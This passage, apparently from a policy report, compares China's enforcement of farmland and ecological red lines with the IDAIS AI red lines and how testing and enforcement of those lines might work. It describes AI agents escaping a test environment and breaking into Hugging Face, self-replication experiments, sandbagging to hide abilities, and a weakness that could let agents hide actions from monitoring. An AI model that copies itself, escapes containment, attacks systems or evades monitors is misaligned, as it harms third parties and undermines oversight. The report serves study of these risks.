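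OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, more capable models. This contradicts the Fudan result less than it seems to, because people use those models through the company's servers. A copy of the surrounding software would depend on the original model and would stop working if the company switched that model off. To replicate fully, the system would first have to obtain the model's parameters. Pan and colleagues chose Llama and Qwen partly because researchers can run the whole system locally.

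The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), adds another explanation. Earlier evaluations had split replication into smaller tasks and found that models lacked the creativity, planning or persistence for some of them. The Fudan researchers tested the whole task, which they say requires the same abilities, and again concluded that current systems had crossed the red line.

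Four months later the Shanghai laboratory reached the opposite conclusion. It reported on seven areas, including self-replication, and found no model over a red line in any of them. The two groups, both in Shanghai, most likely disagreed because they drew the "red line" in different places. In the Fudan experiment, a working copy was enough to cross it, but the Shanghai framework reserves red lines for unacceptable outcomes, and a copy that stays in a laboratory would hardly count as one.

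The February 2026 update moved the test closer to the real danger. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as putting a complete, working copy onto other machines without human supervision, whereas the repeated Fudan trials required a copy on the same machine. They also added a scenario with limited resources and repeated threats of termination. AI45Lab, which presents the Shanghai project online, says this risk area covers both the "capability and propensity" to self-replicate. Separating the two would remove much of the confusion over the Fudan paper, which provides evidence of capability but little evidence about whether a system would copy itself unprompted.

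### Which of the five lines can be tested

Testers can now catch violations of the IDAIS lines on replication and cyberattacks fairly reliably. They can gather indirect evidence on weapons and some evidence on deception, but they have no general test for power seeking.

| IDAIS line | What testers can measure | What remains a judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication or improvement | Whether a system produces a working copy when told to | What counts as approval, and how much self-improvement is too much |
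| Cyberattacks | How many simulated attacks a system completes alone | Whether a real attack would cause "serious" harm |
| Weapons | Hazardous knowledge and laboratory skills | Whether the model helps a person "substantially" |
| Deception | Whether a system lies or hides its abilities in a staged situation | Whether it could mislead its testers "consistently" |
| Power seeking | Particular acts, such as taking computing power that nobody offered | Whether the total gain is "undue" |

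Regulators could turn some of these judgments into numbers. For example, they could replace "serious" with a sum of money and choose how far a beginner has to progress before the help counts as substantial. Those choices would be policy decisions, like the Chinese government's choice of 1.8 billion mu, and testers could then apply the figures. For "undue" power, regulators would first have to agree on what to count.

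Liu and colleagues test for "sandbagging", a kind of deception in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, often to avoid more oversight. Sandbagging could make the other tests unreliable. If a model fails a replication test, for example, its answers alone may not show whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers modify the model directly, for instance by retraining it to bring out its most dangerous abilities, because it may be able to do more than it shows under ordinary questioning. Outside researchers can do this with Llama and Qwen, but with a closed model they need the developer's permission.

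## Who answers when a red line is crossed

Even if testers agree that an AI model has crossed a red line, someone with authority still has to declare a breach and act on it. On one view, a line without such an authority is only a request, however carefully scientists have worded it. The opposing view is that developers may respect a line anyway, because they fear the danger or the public's reaction. China's record of punishing officials and the AI industry's behaviour in 2026 provide some evidence on this disagreement.

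### How China finds and punishes breaches

Local leaders are responsible for upholding both the farmland and the ecological red lines. Liu Qin writes in *Ecological red lines* that the central guideline of February 2017 made local Party committees and governments responsible for the ecological lines. Local officials must also protect cropland and prevent unauthorised building on it, according to Dim Sums (2021), a blog on rural China. The county leader who would benefit from a new industrial park is therefore often the person who has to keep it off protected land.

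Peng Yingdeng, a member of the environment ministry's expert panel on impact assessment, told Liu that richer places such as Shanghai would find the ecological lines easier to keep than Yunnan or Guizhou would. Some counties in Yunnan were still trying to build chemical plants. He also warned that the government had simplified its checks before construction, so weak supervision afterwards could allow damage with or without a red line.

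The central government sends its own inspectors to check on local leaders. The first round began in late 2015, according to China Services Info. In the last two months of 2023, teams visited Fujian, Henan, Hainan, Gansu and Qinghai and took 16,700 reports from the public. They summoned 623 officials and publicised 25 typical cases, Business Today (2024) reports. The government held 289 officials accountable for environmental protection problems, according to China Daily's *China holds 289 officials accountable for environmental protection problems*.

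Inspectors stay for only a few weeks, so authorities also use satellites. In one Gansu reserve they monitor human activity by remote sensing, a provincial official said in an article on Fudan University's website. A new mine is easy to see in satellite images, but someone on the ground has to check whether it was permitted.

Penalties for officials range from a warning or demerit to demotion, removal and expulsion. According to China Daily, even a warning blocks promotion for a time, and prosecutors may still take up the case. State-owned companies face the same system. The second round covered six of them, and the authorities punished 336 company officials, 183 through formal Party or government discipline.

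Punishment can be slow. Inspectors examined China Nonferrous Metal Mining Group in August and September 2021, but *Firms punished for damaging environment* (Hou, 2023) reported the penalties for 95 of the group's officials only in February 2023. The authorities punished 29 of them because a subsidiary had not corrected old violations.

### The Qilian Mountains

Central inspectors investigated the Qilian Mountains National Nature Reserve, on the border of Gansu and Qinghai, from 12 February to 3 March 2017 (Zheng 2017, *Severe pollution leads to discipline*). Shine's *China punishes officials over environmental violations in Qilian Mountains* reports that they found excessive mining, illegal hydropower, factories that broke emission limits, and officials who had failed to correct existing problems. There were 144 illegal prospecting and mining rights and 42 illegal hydropower stations, according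 to slides published by the Wilson Center. Gansu had adopted regulations for the reserve 20 years earlier.

On 20 July 2017 the central authorities announced the punishments. CGTN reported that they held Yang Zixing, a vice-governor of Gansu, accountable and removed the heads of provincial land and forestry departments. China Daily's *Environment no small matter* (2017) counts three provincial-level officials and 15 others. The Wilson Center slides put the total above 90, perhaps because they include people punished at lower levels.

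The central document blamed local officials' "lack of environmental awareness" and their failure to carry out policy, according to China Daily's *China tightens environmental supervision in Qilian Mountains* (2017). This may understate their responsibility. Companies get mining rights from government departments, so some officials had presumably approved the mining they were supposed to prevent.

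The companies lost their sites, and scores of coal mines closed within weeks. A deputy director of the reserve later told China Daily that workers had filled in and replanted all 144 mining areas. He also said the Chinese Academy of Sciences had judged the restoration highly successful in 2021.

The land at Qilian was a nature reserve, and Gansu had until the end of 2018 to draw its ecological red line, so Qilian was not strictly a red-line case. But the same local governments now maintain the line, and central inspectors still check their work.

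### Do the lines bind or bend?

The argument that the lines bind rests on senior officials losing their jobs. A vice-governor has much more to fear from an inspection than from a fine that his province would pay. Inspectors have also punished officials in the land departments, which decide who may build. According to China Services Info, the fourth round was the first in which they punished more officials from land departments than from environmental ones.

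The argument that red lines are flexible in practice starts with officials' conflict of interest. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC, 2006) noted that the central government was already preparing to send teams to seven provinces to punish officials who protected illegal polluters. In 2020, three years after the Qilian punishments, authorities in Qinghai were investigating illegal coal mining next to the reserve. In 2021, inspectors in Yunnan found that a developer had built more than 1,000 houses in a protected mountain area. Caixin Global (2021) reports that the company presented them as healthy housing for retired people, a kind of project the government allowed there.

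The numbers of punished officials can be read in two ways. Inspectors' first three rounds led to penalties for about 3,100 people, and return visits to check on corrections led to penalties for more than 8,000. That might mean that the inspectors are persistent, or that many officials ignored them the first time. It would be more useful to know what share of illegal sites inspectors find and what share are still closed five years later.

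This evidence suggests that red lines work best where Beijing is watching. Local leaders can't be sure when inspectors or a satellite will find a mine, which gives them a real reason to comply. But this depends on an authority that can remove them and needs the mine's revenue less than the county does.

### Farmland lost and farmland left

China lost about 113 million mu (7.5 million hectares) of farmland in ten years, an area slightly larger than the Republic of Ireland, without breaching the national red line. China's State Council reported that the third national land survey found 127.86 million hectares of farmland at the end of 2019, down from 135.38 million ten years earlier. The survey used satellite images with one-metre resolution and more than 219,000 staff, according to China Daily's *Land resource survey results released*.

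The remaining 1.918 billion mu was still above the 1.8 billion red line. It was also above the government's 2020 target, which CAST's *Key Data Results of the Third National Land Survey Released* (2021) gives as 1.865 billion. Another decade of equal losses would leave about 1.805 billion, barely above the red line.

The ministry blamed the loss of farmland mainly on changes within agriculture. Global Times' *China has 128 mln hectares of arable land with improved ecosystem* says the rule on replacing farmland used for construction was strictly applied. If so, most of the loss came from changes the rule did not cover, such as turning fields into forest. Business Today's *China's total arable land shrinks nearly 6% from 2009-2019* reports that some farmland was also lost to industry and cities.

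Officials have since reversed part of the decline. Liu Guohong, a vice-minister of natural resources, said that farmland had grown by 17.58 million mu since 2021, a little under a sixth of the earlier loss. He partly credited a system of accountability for farmland protection, according to China's State Council. The government had also introduced economic incentives, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of punishment contributed.

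### Who could declare an AI breach?

Nobody can make a binding finding that a developer has crossed the IDAIS red lines. The international audit the signatories proposed does not exist. Governments can only apply their own laws, as they have tried to do since July 2026.

That month OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws. AI agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests only on 21 July, after searching its internal logs, according to Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome*.

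Several authorities and private parties then responded:

- Hugging Face informed the police. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but did not want to sue, partly because a company of about 200 people could not afford a long case. In early August there was no word of a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).
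- Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI for answers, as Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency.
- The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. It had found no breach and imposed no sanction when Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* appeared.
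- A private lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called it without merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A ruling for California would establish that a company broke state law, but it would leave open whether anyone may build an AI system that can carry out such an attack.

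Like a Chinese county, California can profit from an industry it has to police. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so a government can still act against an industry that benefits it. It may help that Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

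### Did the attack cross the cyberattack line?

The IDAIS line covers cyberattacks that a system carries out autonomously and that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Nobody disputes that a cyberattack took place.

The agents also seem to have acted autonomously. Hugging Face described the attack as "driven, end to end" by AI agents, and OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". California rejects talk of "rogue" AI and says that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. But this is an argument about blame, and a company can be responsible for an attack that its staff did not direct. OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking test, but they had not chosen Hugging Face as a target.

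Serious harm is the one condition still open to dispute. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It found no tampering with its public models. The agents accessed five datasets of customer content and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its losses. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build better defences for the community, so that sum is not an estimate of the damage.

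The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report, among other things, events that cause ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Nothing Hugging Face has described suggests losses on that scale. The bill also exempts events during "structured testing", which might have excluded the attack on Hugging Face because it began in a test.

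The attack's results probably fell short of the line. But the line forbids the *ability* to do serious harm, and agents that could enter several of a company's internal systems could perhaps have done much worse with a different goal. If ability is the test, the attack is strong evidence of a breach. As with the Fudan replication test, nobody has the authority to decide whether results or ability should count.

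A regulator would also have to decide whether to judge incidents together or one at a time. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. Not all of them were successful attacks, and most may have done little damage.

### Pauses without a treaty

OpenAI has paused some of its most important work without a treaty requiring it to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October.

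This is a serious objection to the view that a line needs an enforcer. OpenAI's first pause came about a month after the attack. California took four months to sue, and Chinese authorities announced punishments more than four months after the Qilian inspection. Public pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's pause, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the company's own alarm at what its agents had done.

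The weakness is that OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which repairs were necessary and when to start again. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier.

In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood later reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they reported on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

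Self-policing can still reveal problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A county that inspected its own mines might also report some illegal ones, but its residents would still want someone else to inspect them.

### What an AI line would need

For an AI red line to work as an administrative one does, governments would have to supply four things.

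- **An owner.** Some agency has to answer for the line and have the power to declare a breach. It also needs authority over testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt that it covers the attack. A Commission official disagrees, arguing that it can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.
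- **A monitor.** A satellite can photograph a mine without the owner's help, but nobody can see from outside what an AI agent is doing in a company's data centre. Clubic compares the agents' activity logs to an aircraft's black box, which goes to investigators after a crash. OpenAI keeps the logs and decides what to show. California complains that its subpoenas produced mostly public material and redacted messages.
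- **A penalty.** California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which would hardly deter a company of that size. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more. For harm that nobody could undo, the agency would need the power to halt a training run or a test beforehand.
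- **An appeal.** Tests can be wrong, and experts can disagree about what a line means. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. An appeals body could check whether the agency treats competitors alike. The model should probably stay paused in the meantime, or developers would appeal simply to gain time.

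A national government could set up all of this domestically. Doing it between countries is much harder, because no international authority can dismiss an American or Chinese official who lets a favoured developer cross a red line. Beijing has that power over a vice-governor of Gansu.

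## Whether the shared word helped or distorted the joint statements

No published study seems to have tested whether "red line" helped Chinese and Western scientists agree or left them with different ideas of what they had agreed. Such a study would be difficult because nobody can repeat the IDAIS meeting in Beijing with a different word. The evidence is mostly indirect and consists of the organisers' accounts, the official translations of later statements, and what Chinese officials have said about AI since.

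The word may also have had both effects, making it easier for 24 people to sign the same statement in March 2024 but misleading some people who later read about it.

### Why the word may have helped

Chinese officials already treated red lines as serious limits when the scientists proposed theirs. The State Council had approved ecological red lines across the country, and Premier Li Qiang had asked for a red line for AI two months earlier. An official who heard that AI needed 红线 would have understood that the speaker wanted a binding limit rather than a code of ethics.

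The word may also have helped because Chinese red lines coexist with rapid growth. China has built on an enormous scale since Wen Jiabao announced the farmland line in 2007, so an official has little reason to take a request for red lines as a request to stop building. The government wants AI to develop quickly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which China's cybersecurity standards committee drew up under the guidance of the internet regulator, makes innovation in AI the "top priority" (第一要务). A proposal to halt AI research would have contradicted that policy, while a short list of forbidden acts could fit within it.

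The only direct evidence of how officials reacted comes from the organisers. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, and "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This account has some value as evidence because the same meeting covered existential risk, which officials could have dismissed.

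But the report doesn't name or quote any officials, and the organisers had an obvious interest in a warm reception. It also describes enthusiasm for the whole statement, which called for international collaboration and more safety research funding as well as red lines. The officials may just have liked the prospect of cooperation, which was the focus of the discussion. They may also have been polite to the visiting Turing Award winners, as hosts tend to be.

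A later meeting offers a rough comparison. In July 2025 the scientists took another statement calling for red lines to senior Chinese officials, this time in Shanghai. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes what the scientists told the officials but mentions no reaction. The summary is short and may have left out a favourable one. Still, if the term "red lines" had produced the enthusiasm in Beijing, one might expect the organisers to report some in Shanghai too.

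The organisers' accounts never give the Chinese meaning of 红线 as a reason for choosing the term. Stuart Russell, one of the founders of IDAIS, has given a reason that doesn't depend on that meaning. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports his explanation to journalists in Hong Kong. General-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways, Russell said, that it is hard to write down what being safe means, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do.

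### Why it may have distorted

A Chinese official who knows the ecological red line might expect an authority to draw the line, publish a list of permitted activities and revise the map every five years. The scientists' ban on replication fits this expectation quite well, because it allows copying with human approval. The official might then assume that the government can grant exceptions to the other lines too. The 2022 notice on ecological zones exempts major projects with central backing, and the obvious equivalent for AI would be a model trained for the armed forces or named in a national plan.

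A reader of the Global Call, with its prohibitions "under any circumstances", would assume that a red line allows no exemptions. That reader and someone who assumes exemptions are possible could sign the same sentence and discover their disagreement only when a developer applied for one.

Other readers might take "red lines" as a warning between rival states. The Beijing statement makes this reading slightly more likely, because its roadmap would deny global markets to countries whose regulations failed an international audit. An official who has watched the United States restrict chip exports to China could see this as another set of foreign conditions backed by sanctions. An American who sees "red lines" and "Beijing" in the same headline may think first of Taiwan.

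Readers may also have different dangers in mind. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI in a September 2026 essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. An official with the same priorities could sincerely support red lines for AI while thinking mainly of what chatbots say about the Party. But it would be unfair to blame the term "red line" for this, since "AI risk" or "AI safety" would hide the disagreement equally well.

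All of this is inferred from how people use the word elsewhere. No signatory seems to have complained in public that colleagues from the other side misunderstood a red line. The signatories were also better placed than most readers to avoid that mistake, because they had the five rules in front of them and many worked on AI professionally. Zeng and colleagues, writing mainly for other researchers, use "redlines" for limits that prevent AI from threatening human existence, without any suggestion of lines on a planning map.

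In the best-documented disagreement about AI red lines, the Fudan team and the Shanghai laboratory differed over whether a working copy on a laboratory machine crossed the line on replication. Both groups are in the same city, so this disagreement wasn't between countries either.

Distortion seems more likely among people who saw only the headlines. In the British press, Cuthbertson (2025), in *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself*, reported that the Fudan researchers saw their result as an early sign of rogue AI. A reader of that headline would not guess that the researchers had told the systems to copy themselves. This misunderstanding comes from using one dramatic phrase for both a laboratory result and the disaster that the experiment was supposed to help prevent, and has nothing to do with Chinese administration.

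### What the Chinese texts show

The official translations are a better place to look for distortion because they show what Chinese readers read. IDAIS issued the Beijing statement in Chinese and English, but only two sentences of the Chinese version, both from the introduction, were available for comparison. The five red lines themselves still need to be compared line by line.

The two available sentences are a reasonable translation, with a small shift in meaning. In the English, scientists and governments achieved "coordination" during the Cold War and need to "coordinate" again. The Chinese uses 合作 (cooperation) both times, which implies a slightly closer relationship, because rivals can coordinate, for instance by agreeing not to do something, without cooperating much.

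Four choices in the rest of the Chinese text would matter most:

- Does the title contain 红线? Later Chinese texts call the document 北京共识 (the Beijing consensus), but that could just be a short name.
- How does it translate "should be able to"? A phrase with 能够 would keep the reference to ability. 不能 would blur it, because 不能 can mean either that a system is unable to do something or that it must not.
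- Is "unduly" 过度 or 不当? The first means "excessively", which suggests that a tester should measure how much power a system has gained. The second means "improperly", which suggests asking whether it had permission.
- Is "approval" 批准 or 同意? 批准 is the usual word for a formal decision by an authority, such as the State Council's approval of a province's red line. 同意 is closer to plain consent.

The statement from the next meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, appears in full in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). AIR is Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, whose founding dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, also helped to found IDAIS. Both versions of the 2026 London statement appear in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The table compares some of the terms.

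| English | Official Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red lines (Venice) | 红线 | red lines |
| safety case (Venice) | 论证; 安全案例; 安全报告 | argument; safety case or example; safety report |
| tripwires (Venice) | 预警触发点; 预警机制 | early-warning trigger points; early-warning mechanism |
| domestic authorities (Venice) | 本国监管部门 | the country's own regulatory departments |
| responsible scaling policies (Venice) | 负责扩大政策 | responsible enlargement policies |
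| domestic capacity to evaluate (London) | 自主评测能力 | independent capacity to evaluate |

"Red line" translates better than almost any other technical term. The Venice translators used 红线 every time, while they translated "safety case" in three ways. A Chinese reader could easily miss that 论证 in the summary and 安全报告 further down refer to the same document. The Chinese summary also omits "prior to deploying", so it doesn't make clear that developers must argue their case before release, though a later passage does mention approval before further training or deployment.

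Even "unacceptable risk", the plainest alternative to "red line", has no fixed Chinese translation. The first IDAIS statement, from October 2023, warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity". The IDAIS website translates "unacceptable risks" literally as 不可接受的风险, but an account of the meeting from Tsinghua AIR uses 不可容忍的风险, "intolerable risks". The difference is small, though a government might reluctantly accept a risk that it would never call tolerable. This modestly favours 红线, which at least gives both sides the same image.

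The translation of "domestic authorities" as 监管部门 gives some support to the worry about administrative lines. The English could cover a new safety institute or a court, whereas 监管部门 suggests a government department that supervises an industry. This would mislead a Chinese reader only slightly, since the scientists wanted governments to regulate developers.

The worst mismatch is in the London statement's figures and has nothing to do with red lines. The English version warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese version has 数千亿美元 (hundreds of billions of dollars) and 数千万条生命 (tens of millions of lives). The Chinese figure is about ten times smaller for money and about ten times larger for lives. This was presumably a slip, but it suggests that nobody compared the two versions very closely and that careful readers should check more than the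 metaphors.

### The word after Beijing

Later IDAIS statements used "red line" less consistently than the Beijing meeting might suggest. In Venice, the scientists kept the term and referred to the five red lines listed in Beijing. They proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as these.

The scientists also added "early-warning thresholds" (预警阈值), levels of ability at which a model might be about to cross a red line. Under the Venice plan, a new model could be over the threshold if its developer found that it could complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to another machine. The developer would then need a much stronger argument that the model was safe, and a government could require independent experts to approve that argument before any more training. A model well below the threshold would need only limited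 testing.

The thresholds did not replace the red lines, since they were meant to warn that a model was approaching one. Regulators need to know about a dangerous ability before a model uses it, which seems enough to explain why the scientists added the thresholds. There is no sign that they did so to clear up a misunderstanding between languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists early-warning thresholds among the first day's session topics, and the statement compares them to the safety policies that AI companies already had.

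The Shanghai statement of July 2025 made red lines central again. According to the organisers' summary, it called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The emphasis on actions is a change from the Beijing statement, where several lines forbade an ability. One possible reason is that the Fudan team had by then reported that ordinary downloadable models could copy themselves, so a ban on that ability had arguably already failed, though a ban on doing it unasked had not. This is a guess, since the summary doesn't explain the wording, but Xudong Pan, the Fudan paper's first author, did sign the Shanghai statement.

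Chinese coverage of the Shanghai meeting did not always use the term "red lines". A short report by the news site Huanqiu describes the Beijing consensus as having dealt with 对AI风险的划定, the "delimiting" of AI risks. Chinese officials use the verb 划定 for drawing red lines, but here its object is "risks". The report adds that the scientists wanted to put a 紧箍咒 on AI to prevent misuse. This is the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a gold band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. The image implies that the creature breaks the rules first and suffers afterwards, which is roughly what the scientists hoped to avoid. This is only one brief article, but it shows that a Chinese journalist could describe the Beijing statement without its main term.

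In their April 2026 London statement, the scientists used neither "red line" nor 红线. They asked governments and developers to set "frontier cyber capability thresholds" (前沿网络能力阈值). A model that reached a threshold would be tested before release, and its developer would delay the launch if necessary. The scientists noted that such delays need not be permanent, but they asked for the thresholds to be fixed in a "legal compact" (法律契约), which would have more legal force than a voluntary promise.

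The change of subject probably explains much of the change in vocabulary. The London statement is mainly about criminals and terrorists who use AI to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and it mentions loss of control only as a later danger. A rule about what a system must never do by itself is less useful when a person directs the attack. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Beijing list had a red line on helping people design weapons, and the scientists could have extended it.

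The London meeting weakens the claim that Chinese and Western scientists need the term to agree. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in both the Beijing and London meetings, and in London the group agreed on fairly demanding measures without using it. By then, however, they had been meeting for two and a half years, and a familiar term may be more useful at a second meeting than at a fifth.

### Ties between the scientists, and what governments already feared

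Perhaps the scientists would have agreed whatever they had called their list. Eleven of the 24 people who signed in Beijing had signed the first IDAIS statement less than five months before. Six people, including Yao, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues including Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

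These ties continued between the formal meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a visit to Yao's college by a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the Venice meeting with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal to scientists from East and West. Scientists on opposite sides of a political conflict can evidently agree on a danger without borrowing the term "red line" from land-use planning.

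Chinese interest in catastrophic risk was also older than the Beijing statement. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and to international meetings. According to MIRI, the Chinese government was willing to discuss global AI governance by 2017.

In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, the government's first AI safety framework warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Replication and power seeking are also the first two items on the scientists' list. The shared term could have helped the statement influence officials, who may have recognised its language, but both texts could just as easily have drawn on the same research.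 The newspaper's account of the framework describes these dangers as risks without calling them red lines.

Shared fear can explain why people agree about a risk, but it doesn't explain why they would agree to prohibit something. The scientists had proposed a ban on AI improving itself without human approval and help. The preface to TC260's Framework 3.0, a later Chinese policy document, says that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement. It calls for 关注和警惕, "attention and vigilance", about whether the speed and direction of AI might exceed human control, rather than for a ban. A word such as "red line" might still help people move from agreeing about a risk to agreeing on a prohibition.

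Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who signed the Shanghai statement, comes closest to the view that the two sides already agreed. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, he told reporters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks", and that the difference was in "how risks are framed and prioritised". He wasn't asked about 红线. His remark about agreement supports the idea that the word made little difference, but his remark about framing suggests that it did matter, because a red line is one way of framing a risk.

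Personal ties and shared concern seem to best explain why the scientists kept meeting and signing statements, but they explain much less about why the Beijing statement was a list of bans. Xue Lan might have signed a paper on "unacceptable risks" just as readily, and that paper could have been written without banning anything.

### The vocabulary of the government talks

Governments have been talking about AI in other terms. In 2025 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" on AI, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. The two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous one took place in May 2024, under Joe Biden, according to Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University who published an article on the talks in September. She wanted the two governments to manage shared risks and avoid an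 AI crisis. Neither government's own record of the 2026 talks has yet been checked for the term "red line" or 红线.

Chinese statements around the talks favour terms other than "red line". On 15 September 2026, with Xi's visit to Washington approaching, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was committed to "the bottom line of security" in AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Chinese term is presumably 底线, whose dictionary sense fits here because he was describing a minimum that China itself would keep.

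"Guardrails" (护栏) is another term that competes with "red lines". In October the overseas edition of People's Daily ran the headline AI"越界"?国际社会探索设立"护栏" ("AI 'crossing the line'? International community explores setting up 'guardrails'"). The headline writer described the problem as crossing a line but still used "guardrails" rather than "red lines" for the response. In January, Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding launched a project on "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails" with a venture capital firm as its partner (Peking University iGCU, 2026).

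There is a plausible diplomatic reason to prefer these words. Between Beijing and Washington, "red line" already refers to Taiwan and the other three subjects on Xi's list, and a diplomat who added AI might seem to be making a fifth demand, whereas "guardrail" implies no accusation. None of these speakers has given this reason, however, and Chinese writers on AI also use 底线 in purely domestic discussions. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposes "safety bottom lines" (安全底线) to prevent an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl. His proposals include safety thresholds and planning for the worst case. Much of this could appear in an IDAIS statement, although his title and abstract do not use 红线.

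Chinese officials may therefore have found the word familiar in 2024 but not wanted to use it in negotiations in 2026. If so, any help the word gave the scientists did not extend to the governments they were trying to persuade.

### What would settle the question

An experiment with readers could test the claims about the word most directly. Researchers would show Chinese participants the same five rules under one of three labels, 红线 (red line), 底线 (bottom line) or 不可接受的风险 (unacceptable risk). English speakers would see the equivalent labels. Everyone would say whether they supported the rules, who should enforce them, and whether a government could grant an exception.

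If the word helps, Chinese readers should support the rules more often when they are labelled 红线. Detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 per cent would require about 390 people for each label, under the usual statistical assumptions. Similar support under each label would suggest that the word makes little difference.

Distortion is harder to detect because Chinese readers might expect the state to grant more exceptions than English speakers do, whatever the rules are called. The researchers would therefore have to test whether this gap is wider for "red line" than for "unacceptable risk". To find a ten-point difference between the gaps, they would need roughly twice as many people for each label in each language. They should also recruit some civil servants, because students may never have had to deal with an ecological red line.

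The experiment would show how people read the label now, but researchers would need the drafts of the statement to find out what happened in Beijing in March 2024. If the early drafts said "unacceptable risks" and an argument ended when someone suggested "red lines", that would be good evidence that the word helped. If "red lines" was in the first draft and nobody discussed it, the word probably mattered less. The drafts would also show whether the Chinese and English versions developed together or someone translated a finished text.

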